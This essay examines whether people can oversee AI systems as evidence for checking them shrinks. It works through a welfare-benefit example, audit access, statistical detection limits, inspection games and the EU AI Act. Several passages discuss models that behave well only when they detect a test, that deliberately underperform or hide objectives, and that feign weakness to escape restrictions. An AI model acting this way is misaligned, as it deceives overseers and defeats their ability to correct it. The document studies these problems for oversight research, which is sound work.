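# Can humans still oversee AI as the information needed to check it shrinks?

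## What human oversight requires people to know

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor what an AI system does, judge it and can correct it, during use or afterwards. Laws require oversight, companies promise it, and governments cite it when they hand decisions to machines. Oversight depends on information. Someone who cannot find out what a system did, or why, can still approve its output but has no basis for rejecting it. This information can shrink when companies keep material secret, when records are never made or are lost, and when systems produce more than anyone can read.

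An AI system might review a welfare agency's files overnight and recommend stopping one person's unemployment benefit because that person has missed several appointments. An official must then approve or reject the recommendation, with more recommendations in the queue.

Two real programmes came close to this. In the Netherlands, an algorithm flagged some childcare benefit recipients as possible fraudsters, and a civil servant had to review each flagged case. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the civil servant received no information about why the system had produced a high risk score. In Australia, a 2022 law required a human decision-maker to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cutting payments, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that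 the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024. The number of people affected was 964 according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* and 1,009 according to Information Age's *Govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits*. The Ombudsman also found that officials never began to make the decision the law had assigned to them, a failure that did not depend on AI.

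### What the official and the auditor need

To disagree with good reason, the official in the welfare agency needs to see:

- the facts behind the recommendation, meaning which appointments the person missed, when, and whose records contain them;
- the grounds on which the system turned those facts into advice to stop the benefit;
- facts about the person that the system may lack, such as the risk of homelessness, family or domestic violence and other barriers, all of which the Australian employment department promises to weigh in DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*;
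- the system's history of mistakes, and the kinds of claimant they fall on;
- some evidence from outside the system.

Reviewers can easily overlook evidence from outside a system's own record. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should ask what reference information a judgement needs and whether the system's record can supply it before deciding who checks and how often. The welfare file may look the same whether the claimant stayed at home or came in and a clerk forgot to record the visit. To find out which happened, a reviewer would have to look outside the file, for example by calling the local office.

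The system's stated grounds call for some caution, because an explanation can persuade whether or not the advice is right. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a 2021 experiment in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some of them with machine recommendations. Accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily grasped explanation. The official therefore needs facts to test the system's explanation against.

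Information is also of little use to an official without the time to read it or the power to act on it. The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar conditions and calls approval without them "largely formal". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" and recommends that organisations test a reviewer's real power to judge instead of treating the reviewer's presence as proof of oversight.

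A year later, the claimant has appealed and an auditor arrives. The agency says that a human reviewed the case. Verification means using evidence, not the word of the party being checked, to establish that a claim about an AI system is true. To verify the agency's claim, the auditor needs an audit trail, which is a record that lets someone else later reconstruct what a system did, on what inputs and with whose approval.

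*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a design for software that coordinates AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps without approval of each step. The design treats a human decision as evidence in its own right and records the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. It also distinguishes a log, which is whatever the software writes out, from an audit record, which has rules on how long to keep it, who may see it and how to protect its integrity. In the welfare case, the auditor needs a record of the information presented, because an approval and a time alone would not show whether the official knew of the claimant's violent home and approved anyway, or never saw the note.

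One file reveals little about the agency's general practice, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) asks for rejection and correction rates, the reasons for rejections, the time reviews took and the training of the reviewers. The rates are hard to interpret on their own. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers could agree that often because the recommendations were good or because they accepted them without thinking. A high correction rate is ambiguous too, so the same paper recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers.

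### Meaningful human control

The standard that the welfare official should meet is usually called "meaningful human control", a term from arms control. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons, used it in *Killer Robots* (2013), which called for a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under such control. A background paper by Article 36 (2016) derives the idea from two premises: that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The paper then lists the elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use; timely judgement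 and a chance to intervene; and accountability.

People soon shortened the phrase to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that once people dropped "over individual attacks", they could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over each attack. Article 36 accepted that "meaningful" was open to interpretation and used it as a placeholder for requirements that states still had to define. The worry behind the second premise was practical. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases in which officers took as little as twenty seconds to approve the output of AI-assisted targeting systems, mainly checking a demographic characteristic.

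Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave meaningful human control a philosophical definition with two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons or the facts were different, the system's behaviour would have to change too. Their example of failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its pictures, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves and would have misclassified a husky in snow. A benefit system could fail the same way. Suppose the legislators' reason for stopping payments is that a person refuses to look for work, but the system responds to missed appointments. The two will often coincide, so the system will look accurate until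 it stops payments to a claimant who missed an appointment while in hospital.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition. The same split could occur between a software supplier and a welfare agency.

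Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A system can satisfy tracking by responding to the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and its acts may trace back to a person who acted long before. Removing the welfare official would not by itself put the system outside human control. But the system's responsiveness must still be verifiable, and that requirement is harder to meet if nobody looks at individual cases. Control also does not guarantee good ends, since an agency that wanted to cut benefits unjustly could have a system fully under its control.

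*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers and managers can work towards. First, the system should have an explicit domain in which it may operate, with moral as well as technical limits. For example, the agency might exclude claimants with a record of domestic violence from automated recommendations. Second, people and AI should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities, so that the official does not mistake a rough risk score for a finding of fact. Third, no one should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, which rules out blaming an official who could not have known better. Fourth, explicit links should connect the system's actions to the decisions of people who are aware of their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues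 therefore want organisations to log all relevant human decisions on design, use and policy, so that anyone can trace an outcome back to the choices behind it. They acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did.

How much a person has to know also depends on what the control is for. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) separates five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. For safety, it may be enough for the welfare official to know when not to trust the system. An official who bears responsibility needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about the case. If claimants are to contest decisions, they need an explanation too. Davidovic observes that if the purpose is only to make the public trust an institution, the appearance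 of control may be enough, and creating that appearance requires hardly any information.

### Control and oversight

Legal texts tend to use "control" and "oversight" loosely. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them by timing and function. Control aims to prevent failures before or during a system's operation. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and involves detecting failures, repairing them or giving people an incentive to avoid future ones. A welfare official who can reject a recommendation to stop a payment before it takes effect exercises control. An auditor who examines a year of decisions and a minister who decides whether the agency may use the system both exercise oversight.

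The boundary between control and oversight is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person watches a running system and exercises control in response to what they see. They concede that the same production-line inspector can count as part of a controlled system or as its overseer, depending on where managers draw the system's limits. Common usage, including that of the EDPS, also applies "human oversight" to live supervision, and this wider sense is more convenient for discussing what people can know.

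Control and later oversight both depend on someone being able to detect failures. Control fails if the official cannot recognise a bad recommendation in time, and some systems, such as those that manage fuel injection in a car, run too fast for any person to step in. Later oversight has more time, but it can only repair reversible harm. An agency that wrongly stopped a benefit can pay the missed money later, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Firms also have reasons to hide failures or not to look hard for them, so Manheim and Homewood want those who claim to supervise a system to document how they do it, which risks they cover and what weaknesses they know of, and to let outsiders review the claim.

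### Who checks, and with what access

Three kinds of checker recur in arguments about AI. The person who reviews a decision, like the welfare official, works inside the organisation, has minutes to decide, and sees only what is on the screen. An outside auditor or regulator has more time and may have legal powers, but usually arrives after the event. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts these external audits with those by an organisation's own team, which outsiders tend not to regard as independent and whose results they rarely see.

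The third checker is a state checking whether another state is keeping an agreement. Suppose two governments agree that a human will decide on every attack. Neither can summon the other's officers or demand its military logs, so each depends on inspections the other accepts and on whatever information it can gather itself. It is hard to tell from abroad whether a person is deciding on an attack or just pressing a button when prompted.

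Much of what outside checkers can learn about an AI system depends on the kind of access they have to its model, the trained program at the system's core.

| Access | What it permits | What an auditor of the welfare system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending a model inputs and seeing its outputs, and nothing more | Submit invented claimants who differ only in nationality and compare the recommendations |
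| White-box | Examining or further training the model through its weights (the numbers that training has set) and its internal activity | Look for the internal features that drive a recommendation |
| Outside-the-box | Seeing what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, internal test results, documents and staff | Find out whether the developer already knew of the error |

These kinds of access help checkers answer different questions, and a checker may have one without the others. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns that black-box access may not be enough for rigorous auditing. The audit gap is the difference between the access that a rule's evidence requires and the access that independent checkers have. The auditor may also have to ask two organisations for access. The developer has the model and its test results, while the agency has the audit trail of decisions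 about claimants. The agency is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whoever built it.

### Five ways the information goes missing

Information can be *withheld*, meaning that it exists but its holder refuses to share it. This hurts the outside auditor and the foreign state most, since neither has the files. It also affects the official if the supplier treats its scoring method as a trade secret. A court or a new law can reverse a refusal, at least within one country.

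No order can produce information that nobody recorded. The official who saw the screen that morning may not notice the loss. It affects the auditor a year later, when nobody can say what was on that screen. A foreign state is even worse off, because it may not be able to tell whether a record never existed or the other side is hiding it.

*Deletion* hurts the same latecomers. It can also hurt the official, who may have weighed the case properly and can no longer prove it.

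Some information remains available but is hard to interpret. Large language models have billions of parameters, and the EDPS notes that even experts struggle to interpret their internal workings. A checker with white-box access can therefore see the parameters without understanding what they mean. This affects all three checkers, but the official is the least likely to make sense of them, having only minutes and no specialists to consult.

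Finally, a system can produce material *faster than anyone can review it*. This first affects the official who has to work through a queue of decisions. An auditor can review a sample, but the EDPS points out that sampling examines decisions only after they have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may never be found. A state inspecting another state would also have more records than it could review, if it obtained them at all.

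## The argument that control fails without evidence

The worry that people lose control of AI when information goes missing amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can control an AI system only if they can detect its faults.
2. They can detect its faults only if they have evidence that differs between a sound system and a faulty one.
3. Such evidence is shrinking.
4. Therefore control is failing.

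The need for evidence that differs follows from probability, and simple mathematics shows how much depends on it. Whether such evidence is shrinking is an empirical question. What a system can do partly determines whether control always requires detection.

### Records that look the same

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a welfare agency's system wrongly stops payments to claimants who are in hospital. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability given new evidence, the auditor multiplies the odds of a fault by the probability of seeing the evidence if the system is faulty, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is sound. If the agency's files would look the same in both cases, this ratio is 1, and the auditor's estimate should stay at 10% however many files the agency hands over.

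Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a result of this kind for language models. An evaluator gives a model a finite set of tests and sees only its answers. The evaluator hopes to learn from these answers whether the model is aligned, meaning that it would follow the intended rules in every situation, including untested ones. If two hypotheses about the model assign the same probability to every possible set of answers, no decision rule that uses only the answers can tell the hypotheses apart.

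This matters in practice because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test, and badly otherwise, gets the same test results as one that always behaves well. The signs can be slight, such as a pattern in how evaluators word their prompts. The model need not be trying to deceive anyone, since one that has overfitted to the style of the tests would get the same results.

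To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when a prompt with the same meaning lacked them. Ordinary training methods were enough, but the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident. The theorem covers only evaluators who rely on behaviour. A model's internal activity may differ even when its answers are the same, so Santos-Grueiro recommends adding evidence from that activity.

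### How different the records have to be

The records of a faulty system and a sound one usually fall somewhere between identical and plainly different. Statisticians measure how far apart they are with the total variation distance. For any set of possible records, such as all case files that contain more than ten complaints from hospital patients, each system has some probability of producing a record in that set. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities across all such sets. It is 0 when the systems produce the same records with the same probabilities, and 1 when no record could come from both.

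Any test an auditor might use comes down to choosing a set of records that will raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a sound system's record falls in the set, and the miss rate is the probability that a faulty system's record falls outside it. The two rates add up to 1 minus the difference between the chance of an alarm for a faulty system and the chance for a sound one. Since that difference can never exceed the total variation distance, every test obeys the same limit:

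false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

At a distance of 0.9, the rates of false alarms and misses add up to at least 0.1, so an auditor might manage 5% of each. At a distance of 0.3, they add up to at least 0.7, so an auditor who accepts false alarms for 10% of sound systems will miss at least 60% of faulty ones. An alarm is also weaker evidence of a fault. If the auditor starts with a 10% estimate that a system is faulty, an alarm from the better test raises it to about 68%. An alarm from the worse test raises it to 31% at most, so more than two-thirds of such alarms would be false.

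Frequent false alarms can wear reviewers down. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses an incident in April 2025 in which two men allegedly carried firearms past AI-powered scanners and human screeners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. The paper suggests that the screeners may have tired or lost faith in the scanner after searching many people who had no weapons. Nobody has confirmed that explanation, but it shows how a test that raises too many false alarms could lead its users to miss real threats.

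Deleting part of a record or summarising it can never increase the distance, because an auditor with the full record could shorten it the same way and run the same tests. But a summary can preserve the whole distance. If sound and faulty systems differ only in whether payments continue during hospital stays, a list of hospital dates and payment dates is as useful as the complete files for telling them apart.

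The limit describes the best possible test, and real auditors may do much worse. A company can reduce the distance between the records that reach an auditor by withholding records, deleting them, or never making them. If the records are unreadable, the distance may be large, but the auditor cannot tell which differences matter.

### Rare faults and small samples

Even a fault that is obvious in a file goes unnoticed if nobody reads that file. If the welfare system gets 1 in every 1,000 decisions wrong, a random sample of 200 cases has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of containing at least one error, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. An auditor who reads 200 files would therefore find nothing and report no problem more than four times out of five, despite the fault. Even a clean sample of 3,000 would not show that the system is free of faults, since an error ten times rarer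 would be absent from it about three times out of four.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the files contain enough information to recognise only three errors in ten, a sample of 3,000 has about a 59% chance of revealing a fault, and the auditor needs about 10,000 files to get back to 95%. If the error leaves no trace in the files, no sample is large enough. Faults may cluster, so an auditor who already suspected a problem with hospital patients could start with their files and would need far fewer.

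### When someone has a reason to cheat

Companies and agencies may also break rules on purpose, and audits then serve mainly to deter them. Game theorists study this with inspection games. Suppose a supplier gains g by skipping a required safety test. A supplier that is caught keeps the gain but pays a penalty of 20g. The auditor inspects with probability q and, if it inspects, detects the cheating with probability d. The expected penalty is q × d × 20g, which exceeds the gain only if q × d is above 5%.

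*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models an agent that submits its reasoning for possible audit. In this variant, an agent caught cheating also loses what it gained. With the same penalty, and ignoring the cost of preparing a report, the threshold falls slightly, to one in 21, or about 4.8%.

| Chance that an audit detects the cheating | Audit rate needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Audit rate needed if the cheat also loses the gain |
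|---|---|---|
| 90% | Above 5.6% | Above 5.3% |
| 30% | Above 16.7% | Above 15.9% |
| 5% | No rate is enough | Above 95.2% |
| 4% | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

With poor evidence, deterrence therefore takes more resources at first and then becomes impossible at that level of penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example in which an auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and recognises a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. The paper concludes that better detection and better targeting help more than extra auditors.

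Raising the number of inspections by a tenth has the same effect as raising the detection rate by a tenth. Improving detection has the advantage that automated checks can do it at almost no extra cost. The detection rate also limits the share of deficiencies an audit can catch, so an auditor who inspected all 20 controls would still catch only 80% of them. The three-year figure is calculated as if each audit had an independent chance of catching a deficiency. If the auditor missed a deficiency because the organisation keeps no record of it, next year's audit will probably miss it for the same reason.

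Heavier penalties can substitute for evidence if the auditor's effort is fixed, because doubling the penalty halves the threshold. But auditors also choose how much effort to make. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" in which a larger penalty lowers the rate of audits in equilibrium, while the rate of compliance depends only on the auditor's own payoffs. When a heavier penalty deters some cheating, the auditor has less reason to inspect, so inspections fall until cheating returns to the level at which inspecting is just worth the effort. Researchers have disputed how well this result holds in repeated games and in games with more players. In any version, a penalty has no effect on cheating that an audit could never detect.

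### The audit gap and fragile assurance

The mathematics does not settle whether people checking real AI systems have the evidence they need. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the terms "audit gap" and "fragile assurance" to describe cases where they lack it.

Seth and Sankarapu measure the audit gap for one law or policy at a time, and they count only the access that independent checkers routinely obtain. Their scale starts at black-box access and rises through documents about the model, partial access to its internals and full access to its internals, up to access backed by state power. If a law calls for a developer to show that its model has no hidden objectives, and outsiders can only send the model prompts, the gap covers most of the scale. They have coded 21 legal and policy instruments this way, and they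 acknowledge that the coding depends partly on judgement, because somebody has to decide what access counts as routine.

*Fragile assurance* defines a safety claim as fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence behind the claim does not support the conclusion drawn from it. A fragile claim may still be true, but it is a mistake to treat it as better supported than it is.

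Whether a claim is fragile depends on its content as well as on the access available. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can set limits on bias, measure robustness against specified inputs and show that a model has a certain ability, but not that they can prove a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. For example, a model that writes working malicious code once has shown that it can, but a hundred failures would not show that it can't, because it may be holding back.

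One objection is that regulators already accept statistical evidence of safety for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand comparatively well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products operate in. Advanced AI models have no similar limits yet. This is a reason to trust test results less when conditions change, but they are still useful for narrower claims.

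Access to a model's internals would help. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But independent checkers working under current laws do not have the access this requires. A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies deception in the test scenarios, which would make internal evidence fragile too. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want several kinds of internal evidence to agree before anyone relies on them. If that proves unworkable, they think governments should ask developers to prove narrower claims.

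### Is the evidence shrinking?

Seth and Sankarapu believe the audit gap is widening, but they call this a qualitative judgement and say they lack the data to measure a trend. Some of their evidence points the other way. The UK AI Security Institute and three other organisations that test models, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, have expanded their voluntary work with developers before models are released. In support of their view, they report that Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer its models, although Anthropic has continued such research. They also cite changes of emphasis in government, such as the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in 2025, though a new name is weak evidence that checkers have less information.

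Seth and Sankarapu do show that governments have begun to ask for proof of more demanding claims. Evidence can fall short of what rules require even as the total amount grows. The premise is easier to defend in this relative form. Researchers can test whether evidence is also shrinking in absolute terms by measuring disclosure.

A rival diagnosis is that the records exist but people lack the capacity to check them. Orban (2026), in *Civilizational Metamaterials*, imagines an environmental agency that used to receive 200 permit applications a year and spent about 40 hours verifying each. AI-assisted consultants then start submitting 2,000 a year that appear similar in quality. Checking them all would take 80,000 hours instead of 8,000, with no additional staff. Orban predicts that officials will stop deciding, because checking takes too much time and approving a false application is too risky.

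The example is hypothetical, and overloaded reviewers do not always behave this way. Officers who took as little as twenty seconds to approve targets kept approving them. Reviewers are more likely to freeze if they expect blame for a bad approval, and to approve everything if they expect blame for delay. In both cases, a record that nobody has time to read gives no more control than a missing one. An agency can address the lack of time by hiring more reviewers or accepting fewer applications, but neither would supply a missing record.

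### What the person in the loop can do

Evidence gives people control only if they can act on it. Chiodo and colleagues analyse this by borrowing the idea of an oracle machine from the mathematical theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their version the outside source is a person. A question counts as real only if the answer can affect which output the machine produces, and the power to stop the machine altogether does not count. This gives three kinds of arrangement:

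- *Trivial monitoring*: the machine asks no real questions. A welfare official can block a recommendation or let it through, but cannot change it.
- *Endpoint action*: the machine asks one real question at the end, and the answer becomes the output (a "many-one reduction"). The system might list several options for a claimant and leave the official to choose.
- *Involved interaction*: the machine asks more than one real question, with no fixed limit (a "Turing reduction"). The system might ask whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, recalculate and then ask something else.

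A person overseeing an automated system can have less influence over a decision than it appears. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score could amount to a solely automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. Chiodo and colleagues classify this arrangement as trivial monitoring, even though a person seemed to make the final choice. The lender's reviewer considered no data besides the score, so a machine could easily have done the same job.

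Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to notice errors and bring in their own values. But they also claim that it creates an unavoidable conflict between explainability and clear responsibility. As the person and the machine exchange more questions and answers, the person understands the process better and can steer it, but it becomes harder to tell afterwards whose contribution caused a bad result. They contend that even a full log may not show this, because each answer changes what the machine does next and each question changes how the person sees the case.

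They argue for this conflict informally and do not prove it. The weak step is their claim that predicting what will happen is the same as explaining what has happened. Nobody can predict a chess game from its opening position, yet anyone who knows the rules can follow it afterwards from a list of moves. An oracle machine is deterministic by definition, so an auditor who has the program and a log of the person's answers can replay the whole run. The auditor can also change one answer and see what follows, at least until the machine asks something that the person never had to answer.

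Real AI systems are harder to replay, since many choose outputs partly at random and suppliers update them. Nobody can replay the person at all. So the conflict exists, but calling it unavoidable goes too far, because its severity depends a good deal on what the organisation recorded.

Good records do not guarantee control either. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues recount the sequence, which investigators later reconstructed to fractions of a second. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the person as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car had information that could have prompted a person to brake, but the system did not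 pass it on in time. The driver, not Uber, faced criminal liability. Other failures that Chiodo and colleagues list, such as fatigue, poor training and fear of speaking up, would persist even with complete records.

### Control by limiting what a system can do

People can sometimes keep control without finding out whether a system is faulty. If the welfare system can only draft letters and cannot stop a payment, a hidden flaw in its judgement can do only limited harm.

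*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives formal support to this idea. It considers a designer who does not know what an AI system can do or what it prefers. The system can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, but it cannot pass a test beyond its abilities. In one example, the designer tests the system and then decides which actions to permit. The system's preferred action differs from the designer's by an unknown amount, called its bias.

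If more capable systems are less biased, testing works as well as knowing everything about the system. The designer can offer more freedom to systems that prove their ability, because weak systems cannot fake it and strong ones gain nothing by hiding it. If more capable systems are more biased, the designer wants to restrict them more tightly, but they can escape the restrictions by performing like weak ones. Testing is then useless, and the designer's best choice is to permit the same set of actions for every system.

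Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately simple, and real systems will not fit neatly into either case. The result still weakens the premise that control always requires people to detect faults, because the fixed set works without revealing which kind of system the designer has. But limits strict enough for a biased system will also hold back a harmless one.

A limit also helps only if it holds, and somebody has to establish that it does. That is often easier than establishing how the system will behave. An auditor can check whether the welfare software has permission to stop payments much more readily than whether it will ever misjudge a claimant. Seth and Sankarapu draw a similar distinction in discussing control protocols, which are rules for deploying a model that keep risk low whether or not the model is trustworthy. The protocol limits risk as long as people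 follow it, but it does not show that the model lacks hidden objectives, so it would not satisfy a law that requires evidence about the model itself.

Reversible actions need less evidence before they take effect. Wrongly delaying a letter does little harm if someone corrects the mistake the next day. But someone has to notice the mistake before they can correct it, so reversibility only postpones the need for evidence.

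### Does seeing a system help to control it?

Some scholars doubt that more information gives people more control. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticise the assumption that anyone who can see inside a system can understand and govern it, and list ten limitations of transparency. Exposure changes little if the organisation has no reason to fear it. A company can release so much material that the important part is hard to find. Disclosure may also leave individuals to find, interpret and act on technical information by themselves. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining how a system connects people and institutions, as well as what is inside it. A related paper, *Transparent to whom* (2018), concludes that algorithms cannot be held to account without a critical audience.

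Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) reply in *Reclaiming transparency* that this criticism expects too much of transparency, which reveals what was hidden but does not by itself control anyone. They call it an "indispensable first step" towards accountability. If information comes out and nothing happens, they blame the institutions that should have acted on it. They return to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which people who challenged decisions were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. Even a more powerful appeals body could not have judged those decisions on their merits without the inputs.

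Busuioc and colleagues also distinguish disclosure from explanation. Disclosure gives outsiders documents or data with little editing, while an explanation is an account in which the party under scrutiny chooses what to include. Bayes' rule supports their preference for disclosure. If a company would give the same reassuring explanation whether or not its system was faulty, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of a fault. They also note that most people never need to take on the burden of reading the documents themselves, because journalists, lawyers, academics and campaign groups can do so and raise the alarm on their behalf.

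Both sides can be right, since Ananny and Crawford show that information is not enough for control, while Busuioc and colleagues argue that control still needs it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) challenge the need for transparency more directly in *Accountable Algorithms*, arguing that disclosing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

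Their best example of why disclosure can be insufficient is the US diversity visa lottery, which randomly selects people for a chance to live in the country. Suppose the government published the program, its inputs and the list of winners. An official could still have run the program repeatedly until a favoured applicant won, and the published record would look the same as one from an honest draw. Disclosure also reveals little about systems that change after every decision, and it can be harmful. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, tax cheats would avoid them.

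Kroll and colleagues want designers to build systems that can later prove a few specific things:

- the agency used the same rule for every decision;
- it fixed the rule before it knew who the applicants were;
- anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision;
- no interested party controlled any random inputs.

Cryptographic methods can provide some of these proofs while keeping the rule secret. *Accountable algorithms* (2016), a shorter statement of the argument, recommends working out what overseers need to learn and then making sure they can learn it.

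This challenge shows that control does not require full disclosure, but control still requires evidence. Kroll and colleagues replace a large record with a small one chosen to answer a particular question. In the terms of the error limit, a short proof can preserve the entire distance between a lottery that followed its rule and one that did not, but it may reveal nothing about other faults. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that following a rule consistently does not make it a good rule. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, adds that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so technical tools cannot guarantee that a system does not discriminate. Because of these limits, someone still has to examine the system's results.

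### The version that survives

As stated, the argument claims more than its premises support. If sound and faulty systems leave the same record, nobody can tell from the record whether a system is sound or faulty, so the probability of a fault doesn't change. Someone who had good reason to think faults were rare can still think so, and the argument gives them no reason to believe that AI systems are going wrong.

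The argument is stronger as a claim about *meaningful* human control. A welfare official who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones lacks this kind of control even if every recommendation happens to be good, because the good results depend on the quality of the system and on luck.

The surviving version of the argument applies to faults that could do serious harm and that no reliable limit on the system prevents or contains. People have meaningful control over such a fault only if some record would look different when the fault is present, and that record reaches, in time, someone who can read it and has the power to act. The record can be small, and most of the system can stay secret. But if no such record reaches anyone, others can only take an organisation's word that it has the fault under control.

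This version of the argument has to be applied to one fault at a time. The same welfare agency might have good evidence that its system treats nationalities alike, weak evidence about how it treats hospital patients, and none about what its officials saw before they approved a decision.

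## What laws demand and which records they secure

A law can help people control AI by making someone create a record, keep it and show it to a checker. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires all three for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so the welfare agency's system would be high-risk.

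The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use" (Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Article 14*). The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Deployers must assign oversight to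 competent people who have the necessary training, authority and support, as the European Commission's *Article 26* explains.

These duties would give the welfare official the power to disagree with the system, but they secure less of the information needed to do so well. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks, so the official should learn about its general weaknesses. Article 14 does not guarantee that the official will get the facts of the individual case, such as which appointments the claimant missed, or any evidence from outside the system.

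Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act also does not define how faithful an explanation must be to what the system did, even though it requires overseers to be able to interpret output correctly. A picture highlighting the words that seem to have most influenced a recommendation could satisfy a lenient reading of the rule without revealing the real cause.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

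### When a reviewer takes a decision outside the rules

Adding a person to a decision can also reduce what the law guarantees. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has special safeguards for decisions based solely on automated processing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that a company can avoid these safeguards by giving a person a nominal role, and that outsiders may then learn very little about how the decision was made. The SCHUFA judgment on credit scores narrowed this loophole. The AI Act narrows it further, because people affected by many kinds of high-risk decision can demand an explanation of the system's role even if a human made the final choice.

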